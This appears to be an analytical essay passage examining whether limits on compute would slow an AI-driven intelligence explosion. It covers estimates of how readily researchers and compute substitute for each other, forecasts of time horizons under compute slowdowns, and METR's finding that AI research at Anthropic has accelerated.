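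Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and a company that can easily replace people with computation should respond by using much more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted research compute in operations, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. They then counted how many experiments near the size of a company's largest models the same compute could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. The results conflict because the price of an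 operation fell, while growing models made the price of a near-frontier experiment rise faster than wages.

Neither estimate is strong. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and some of the wage data come from job advertisements and websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. You's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that it spent nine times as much on research compute as on training compute. Any constant ratio would give the same σ, but a ratio that changed over time could give a different one.

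Whitfill and Wu say that their results stayed qualitatively similar in every check, but in one, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 means that a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, although the uncertainty range for this estimate includes 1.

The assumption of a constant ratio matters most for the estimate near zero, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Taken literally, it implies that AI software improved quickly while that number stayed constant, and that a cap on both training and research compute, which would also keep the number constant, need not slow progress at all. A cap on research compute alone would be much harsher, because if training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by a factor of four each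 year. Data on how labs have actually divided their compute could easily overturn this reading.

### An illustration with experiments frozen

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose people account for a third of research spending and experiments for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so this split is at least plausible. Suppose also that both inputs have been tripling every year and that the return to research is 1, so efficiency has been tripling too.

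If experiments stop growing while the number of people still triples, the spending-weighted average gives

growth of effort = (1/3 × ln 3) + (2/3 × 0) ≈ 0.37

which is a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency eventually falls from threefold to 1.44-fold.

A constant weight of one third amounts to assuming that σ is 1. The next table shows the growth in effort for other values of σ, including those that Whitfill and Wu estimated. Without the freeze, effort would grow threefold in one year and 243-fold in five.

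| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effort after one year | Growth in effort after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 1.29-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.89 | 1.42-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1 | 1.44-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.57-fold | 45-fold |

In the first year, values of σ above zero give fairly similar results, but after five years the results differ enormously, so a short freeze would reveal little about the effects of a long one. With σ at 0.5, effort can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, however many people the company hires, whereas with σ at 2.58, people gradually replace experiments and yearly growth climbs back towards threefold.

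Efficiency growth also slows gradually after a freeze, because its pace depends on the current level of effort, which a freeze does not reduce. If λ, β and σ are all 1, efficiency grows 2.33-fold in the first year, 1.82-fold in the second and 1.65-fold in the third, eventually approaching 1.44-fold a year. The total gain over five years is about 17-fold, compared with about 6-fold if growth had dropped to 1.44-fold immediately.

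Even this requires implausible hiring, so adding researchers could hardly make up for fixed experiment compute for long. A lab with 2,000 researchers would have 486,000 after tripling its staff five times. If the number of researchers stopped growing too, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year, for a total gain of about 6.5-fold over five years.

### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

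Growth in research compute is more likely to slow than to stop completely. Cunningham and colleagues mention that power and capital are limited, and that the economy might not grow fast enough to fund ever larger research budgets. In the illustration, if experiments grew 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, efficiency would improve about 1.9-fold a year in the long run.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses a model in which progress depends more heavily on compute, because investment in compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. It forecasts the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper's model implies that the growth rate of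 time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied this proportionality to OpenAI's own projection of its compute, in which growth slows over the coming years. They found that models able to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. If compute stopped growing and the proportionality still held, progress would eventually stop too.

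Much of that result follows from the model's assumptions. The steady growth of compute and capability is consistent with compute driving algorithmic progress, but also with other causes that grew at the same time, such as the number of researchers. The model also assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't show whether AI researchers could make up for the missing compute.

### When AI does the research

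Unlike human labour, AI labour becomes more plentiful as software improves. If an improvement halves the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, builds on this. If AI does all the research and experiments are no obstacle, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort. Progress on a fixed stock of chips then accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger effort more than compensates for ideas getting harder to find, and slows if r is below 1.

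Four of the five central estimates from Erdil and colleagues are above 1, though only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. But research also needs experiments, so in Whitfill and Wu's model, r above 1 is enough only if σ is also above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of effort must exceed 1. With labour at 55 per cent, r would have to be above 1.8, and with labour at a third, above 3. Only the SAT estimate, which is doubtful, is that high.

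If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually stops helping, and progress could accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to produce an explosion.

Other models do not address this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines two ways better technology could increase AI's contribution to research: getting more AI work from the same compute, and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. It explicitly excludes the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments prevents an explosion.

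If total research compute were capped, AI labour would also compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started tiny, but it cannot keep growing at that pace, since it cannot exceed 100%.

### The 15 per cent threshold

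Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. From the relationship between compute and scores, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). Each point gained from software has therefore required about 15 per cent more research effort (ln 3 divided by 7). For progress to keep accelerating, each new point must itself increase research effort by at least that much.

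Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual return by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated the benefit, which would make the true return lower still. Total research effort also rises by a smaller percentage than labour productivity, because experiments don't speed up when staff become more productive.

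The threshold is as uncertain as the return. The leading score on Epoch's index rose by about 12 points in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks training compute grew little over roughly that period. If software accounted for nearly all of that gain while effort tripled, effort grew by only about 9 per cent per point, the same as the estimated return.

The return has probably risen since then too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally put the benefit of the company's internal models at about 12-fold, another tripling from fourfold. If the staff's figures are right and the models responsible were less than about seven points better, the return over that period was above 15 per cent.

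Speed-ups on narrow tasks may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's experiment with AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the agents quickly found easy improvements but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. An agent that soon exhausts the easy ideas adds less to research than its early results suggest.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. In November 2026, METR published evidence that progress at one leading company had already sped up considerably.

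METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

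METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Capability comes from both training compute and better methods, so if only the methods improved faster, they must have improved roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or about four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.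 Cotra guesses that the increase needed by now is about tenfold, close to what the staff reported.

This suggests that AI labour is powerful, but Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from the extra research compute that Tadepalli emphasises.

A cap on research compute could greatly reduce the effect of extra labour. With Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, ten times as much labour speeds up software progress tenfold if experiments grow in proportion, but only about 3.5-fold if they stay constant. If labour and experiments substitute less easily (σ = 0.5), the speed-up under a cap is about twofold, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.2-fold. In each case the initial speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find, unless labour kept growing and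 could still replace experiments. Tadepalli therefore sees the role of research compute at Anthropic as an argument for regulations that restrict research compute.
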